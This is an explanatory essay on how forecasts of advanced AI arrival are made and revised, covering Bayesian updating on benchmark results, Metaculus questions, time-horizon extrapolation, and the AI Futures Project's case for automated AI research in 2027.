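A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People derive timelines from test results either by treating each passed test as evidence that the level is near, or by extending a measured trend until it reaches that level. With either method, a small change in the assumptions can shift the forecast by years.

### How much a passed test should change a forecast

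Suppose timelines are "short" if AI can do all of an AI company's research by the end of 2028, and "long" otherwise. A forecaster gives short timelines a probability of 30 per cent. She expects AI to pass a certain test within a year with probability 0.9 if timelines are short and 0.6 if they are long. When AI passes, she can revise her forecast with Bayes' rule, which is simplest to use with odds:

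odds after = odds before × P(pass | short) / P(pass | long)

Her odds before the test are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Her odds after the test are therefore 0.64, a probability of 0.64/1.64, or 39 per cent. If AI was equally likely to pass either way, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 30 per cent, however impressive the result looks.

A failure would have changed her forecast more. The ratio would have been 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, lowering the probability to about 10 per cent. She had given a pass a probability of 0.69, so the weighted average of her two possible forecasts is 0.69 × 39 + 0.31 × 10, or about 30 per cent, the same as her forecast before the test. Someone who shortens her timeline after every success therefore has to lengthen it whenever an expected success doesn't come.

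Ryan Greenblatt has revised his forecasts in both directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability of very early automation because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought quite plausible. Later, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to a little under 30. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 for everything he had seen in between, which is modest given that many people found the results astonishing. He also warned that his guesses were unstable.

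How much several passed tests should raise the forecaster's estimate depends on whether the tests are independent. They are independent if, once she knows whether timelines are short or long, passing one doesn't make passing another more likely. Passing three independent tests like the one above would multiply her odds by 1.5 three times and bring her to 59 per cent. If all three measure the same thing, a system that passes one is certain to pass the others, so she should stay at the 39 per cent she reached after the first. Winograd schemas, WinoGrande and HellaSwag are close to the second case, because larger models trained on more text reached human scores on all of them within a few years.

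### A question about weakly general AI

Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. To qualify, a system has to pass four tests:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, a version of the Turing test
- resolve Winograd schemas
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
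- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Bundling tests is sensible because a program built for one would fail the rest. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February Ethan Mollick counted all four tests except the Atari game as met: Winograd schemas by GPT-3, the SAT by GPT-4 and the Turing test by GPT-4.5.

During 2026 the site's median forecast was nevertheless 3 September 2027. By then AI had done much harder things than explore 24 rooms, so the date probably depends mostly on when somebody runs the test under the stated rules. The SAT rule may be a greater obstacle, because it is hard to show that a model trained on much of the Internet has seen fewer than ten SAT exams. Mollick's tally omits this problem.

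The Winograd part of the bundle was weak evidence. GPT-3, which passed it by Mollick's count, scored zero on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. A system could evidently resolve pronouns without being able to learn a simple new rule, so the probability of passing if timelines are long, P(pass | long), was much higher than it had seemed when people chose the test.

Even a simple forecasting question can be worded so that a nearly correct prediction about the technology doesn't count as a success. In 2018 Metaculus asked for the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd challenge, and its members predicted 88.7. A language model scored 90.1 per cent on the standard sentences in November 2019, but the site resolved the question as "Ambiguous", presumably because nobody had held the competition since 2016.

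Answers to related questions can also conflict. Metaculus members expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Added to September 2027, their date for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before their median date for the first fully "general" AI, November 2030. Medians from different questions don't have to be consistent, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. But the conflict is still a reason to check what a question requires before quoting its date as "what forecasters expect".

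Experts have not done much better. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked machine-learning researchers' predictions about AI milestones from a 2016 survey and gave them a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering "50 per cent" every time scores 0.25. The researchers' score was 0.19 before the reviewer changed his mind about whether AI had reached two of the milestones.

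### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra's median prediction for the longest 50 per cent time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. She gave a 20 per cent chance that it would be less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance that it would be more than about 40. The record then was about five hours, so her median implied a doubling time of about five months. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. In March Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and she guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

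METR's November result of about a working week is already at the top of her January range. If Astra had a horizon of 40 hours in September and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the best horizon at the end of December should be about 85 hours, closer to her March guess than her January one. Her January guess was off mostly because she assumed too long a doubling time. With 3.6 months, the same method would have given about 46 hours instead of 24.

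She had made the opposite mistake a year earlier, in a survey by the group AI Digest. About half of the survey's questions were about benchmarks related to AI research and the rest were about real-world effects, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Cotra overestimated progress on almost every benchmark but underestimated the leading companies' annualised revenue, predicting $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. The errors in one year's forecasts are therefore a poor guide to the errors in the next year's.

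Her January forecasts also included ten tasks, two in each of five fields. She gave one of each pair an 80 per cent chance of falling to AI by the end of the year, and the other 20 per cent. In August she took stock in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026):

| Field | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
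| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Beaten "in spirit" |

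The journal paper is an ambiguous case because AI had proved results of the required quality, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper alone.

Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. She did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme outcomes, such as the 10 per cent chance she had given to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. People she respected had also told her in January that her forecasts were too optimistic about AI's abilities.

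AI would probably have solved the Olympiad problem early whether timelines are short or long, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A wedding requires months of dealing with caterers, guests and a venue that may cancel, and there is no program to check the result. An AI that organised one without help would be much stronger evidence of flexible planning than another perfect Olympiad score.

### Moving the goalposts

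Believers in short timelines often complain that sceptics call a test a good measure of intelligence until AI passes it, then say it measured something else. Sceptics reply that the tests were poor proxies for intelligence, and that nobody could have known this until AI passed them.

A sceptic may respond to a pass by saying that the test was a poor proxy. Under Bayes' rule, this means that P(pass | long), the probability of a pass if timelines are long, was higher than people had thought. That correction is legitimate only if there is evidence for it besides the pass itself, such as the word associations that solved some Winograd schemas. If a sceptic raises P(pass | long) after every pass without such evidence, no result can count against his view.

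The correction must also apply to failures. If a test depends on a trick, neither passing nor failing it is evidence about general learning. Sceptics who dismissed ARC-AGI once models passed it should not have cited it as evidence while models were failing it.

People who expect advanced AI soon revise their standards too. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened the 80 per cent horizon he thought AI would need to automate programming from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He may well be right, but lowering the requirement shortens a forecast just as faster progress does.

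It helps to write down in advance what evidence would change a forecast. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, did this in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* in July. The time horizon's four-month doubling didn't change his forecast, because he had already expected it. An OpenAI model's disproof of a well-known geometric conjecture didn't either, because the model had worked methodically through known approaches and he assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics anyway. He said he would change his mind if models had sudden insights that rethought a whole problem, which nobody trains them for directly. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October comes close to meeting that condition, because it uses a construction that an expert called completely new. Whether it meets the condition depends on how the model found the construction, which can't be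 seen from the finished proof.

Overall, Wiblin's timelines had shortened by about a year since January, mainly because of useful agents, rising revenue and faster research at Anthropic. AI's poor results at running real businesses were a reason for longer timelines.

He quotes a remark by Paul Christiano from March that there are no longer strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI *isn't* coming soon. This is a weaker claim than saying that it is coming soon. When models failed most tests, that was a good reason to put a low probability on short timelines. Now that models pass, that reason is gone, and the forecast should rest on the other evidence.

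### Extending the trend to a working year

To extrapolate a time horizon, a forecaster needs a starting value, a target and a doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

The number of doublings needed to reach an 80 per cent horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, depends on the starting value. OpenAI's agents have an estimated 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes on the company's ordinary work, which would have to double 12.9 times. Naam calculates that the same models' benchmark scores imply a horizon 33 times as long, or 8.8 hours, which would need 7.8 doublings.

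| Starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 hours (benchmarks) | 28 months, April 2029 | 55 months, July 2031 |
| 16 minutes (ordinary work) | 46 months, October 2030 | 90 months, June 2034 |

The dates count from December 2026. A 33-fold disagreement about what AI can do today changes the forecast by only 18 months at the faster rate. Switching to the slower doubling time matters more, adding 27 months to the benchmark forecast and 44 to the other. Whether agents can "really" do a day's work today may therefore matter less for timelines than the doubling time.

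This assumes that both horizons double at the same rate, which Naam disputes. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If it doubles only once a year, it won't reach 2,000 hours until late 2039. But four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, especially when employees were giving the agents harder work.

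The doubling time may also change. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The benchmark horizon then reaches a working year in 20 months, and the horizon on ordinary work does so in 27. After 36 months, both horizons become infinite. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent longer than the last, the benchmark horizon reaches a working year in 40 months and the horizon on ordinary work in 87. No existing data could distinguish these curves with any confidence, yet their dates for a working-year horizon on ordinary work range from early 2029 to early 2034.

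It is also unknown whether a working year is the right target. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead list this among the "huge weaknesses" of the method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They say it is unclear which horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. However, changing the target has a limited effect. Requiring three years instead of one adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate.

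Rising costs could stop the trend even if the technology allowed it to continue. Wiblin had worried that models were improving mainly by thinking longer and would eventually cost more than people. He largely dropped this concern after an analysis of METR's tasks found that the cost of successful AI work had stayed at about 3 per cent of what a person would cost. The heaviest users spend far more, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI run up $23,000 a day in bills for coding agents. Companies are evidently willing to pay more than a salary when they think the work speeds up research, so cost is unlikely to be the first limit they reach.

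### The case for automated research in 2027

The most detailed forecast of short timelines comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider it likely that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

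Less than three months earlier, even the most optimistic of them gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029. Their largest single reason for changing was METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. They calculate that AI's own contribution accounts for a factor of 1.7, and then use several methods to see when it would lead to full automation:

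| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, extended | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up, extended | Mid-2028 |

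*Research taste* is the ability to choose which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because they draw on overlapping evidence about recent progress, much of it from Anthropic. If Anthropic is a special case or its staff overestimate their speed-up, several of these dates will be wrong for the same reason.

METR's estimate was also very unlikely under the forecasters' own model, which had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Such an unlikely result should raise some doubt about the measurement. Suppose METR was eight times as likely to report this result if the factor really is that high as if it isn't. The probability that the factor is that high would then rise from 4 per cent to only 25 per cent. Keeping only the model runs that match the estimate treats the estimate as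 certain.

Lifland and colleagues could fairly answer that there was little reason to trust the model either, and that Anthropic's own statements suggest the same. They examined several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. METR's report suggests that this assumption was wrong. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

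The group's original scenario predicted some developments too early and others too late. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 per cent. But the speed-up from AI that they infer from METR's report is five months ahead of the scenario.

Cotra reached an even earlier date by a simpler route, arguing in November that if AI speeds up research and faster research improves AI, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This depends on research continuing to accelerate. Suppose research now runs at twice its old speed. If that speed stays constant, the next year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If it doubles every six months, the year will bring more than four years' worth. METR's finding is much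 better evidence for the present speed than for any particular rate of increase.

Others had expected less acceleration or had already allowed for it. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, while Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own forecast. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. In September OpenAI reported strong progress towards its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but cautioned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures such as the number of experiments.

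### Bottlenecks that could take longer

The AI Futures Project considers research taste the missing ability, and its forecast requires taste to improve quickly. In the median run that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Public models score near chance at judging safety proposals, which fits poorly with that result. Unreleased models may be better, but the assumption about taste is still the weakest part of the forecast for 2027.

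Computing power could limit research even if AI had excellent research taste. In Cotra's simple model, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up software progress tenfold. But if every good idea has to wait for chips, more labour achieves nothing. Wiblin thinks replacing a company's whole staff with AI could make research only twice as fast, or ten or twenty times as fast, and that nobody knows which. He also expects AI to be using so large a share of the world's chips by 2030 that computing power for training will grow more slowly after that. Three of the four dates in the extrapolation above are later than 2030.

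Naam thinks the problem is that agents are unreliable in messy work. He doesn't give a date for human-level AI. His figures are better evidence about today's agents than about the next few years, because even from his starting point, agents would be able to do tasks a working year long by late 2030 if the fast doubling time holds.

Russell thinks the approach itself is inadequate. In Stellar Moments, he compares it to investors seeing a steam generator the size of a living room and just building it bigger until it is a power station. He thinks the systems still lack the ability to learn from a few examples and to compute as flexibly as a program does. He also expects the investment bubble to burst unless breakthroughs arrive in time to justify about $3 trillion of spending between 2026 and 2028. A crash would slow every trend that depends on building more data centres.

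"Several breakthroughs away" is not a date, though. Suppose three are missing and one arrives every five years on average, at random. The chance that m expected breakthroughs turn out to be at least three is

1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2)

Over five years m is 1, and the chance is 8 per cent. If AI doubles the pace of research, m is 2 and the chance is 32 per cent. Someone could accept everything Russell says about current systems and still have to take the next five years seriously. But the doubling at Anthropic may not apply here, because METR measured progress along the existing path, and the kind of breakthroughs Russell describes would depart from it.

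Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They expect people and organisations to determine how quickly it has effects. AI may find new drugs sooner, for example, but clinical trials will still take years until someone reforms them. They find that AI still lacks the ability to do open-ended research. In the first round of their own CRUX tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading agents had written.

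Institutions change slowly, which is a good reason to expect AI to transform medicine and office work slowly. This slowness offers less protection against the risks of superhuman AI, because a company can automate its own research without asking hospitals or regulators to change anything. It does help by delaying AI systems' access to power grids and payment systems.

### Results that would change their minds

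Narayanan is one of the few participants in this debate who say what would prove them wrong. In *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Cotra asks how he would react if AI companies began to let their systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move significant sums of money. He replies that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. For the others, the table lists the results that should change their minds by their own arguments.

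| Who | Main bottleneck | Result that should change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Research taste | Judgement stays poor in 2027 while programming keeps improving |
| Cotra | Research labour | Better models arrive, but research stays at about twice its old speed |
| Naam | Reliability in messy work | Agents reach 80 per cent success on employees' own day-long tasks |
| Russell | Learning from few examples | A system of the current type learns a skill unlike anything in its training from a handful of examples |
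| Kapoor and colleagues | Open-ended research and institutional change | Expert reviewers accept papers that agents wrote alone, and companies give AI broad authority |

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models, so outsiders should be able to follow that result. Most of the other results would appear first inside AI companies. Naam wants Anthropic to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has released.

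Cotra gives Narayanan another reason not to wait for public signs. A company that expects AI to improve its own successors has little incentive to perfect a personal assistant now, because the work will be much easier once it has those successors. AI products could therefore remain bad at tasks like planning a wedding until shortly before the companies' internal systems could do almost anything. If she is right, the everyday failures that Naam and others cite would be about as likely on a short timeline as on a long one, so they would be little evidence for either.
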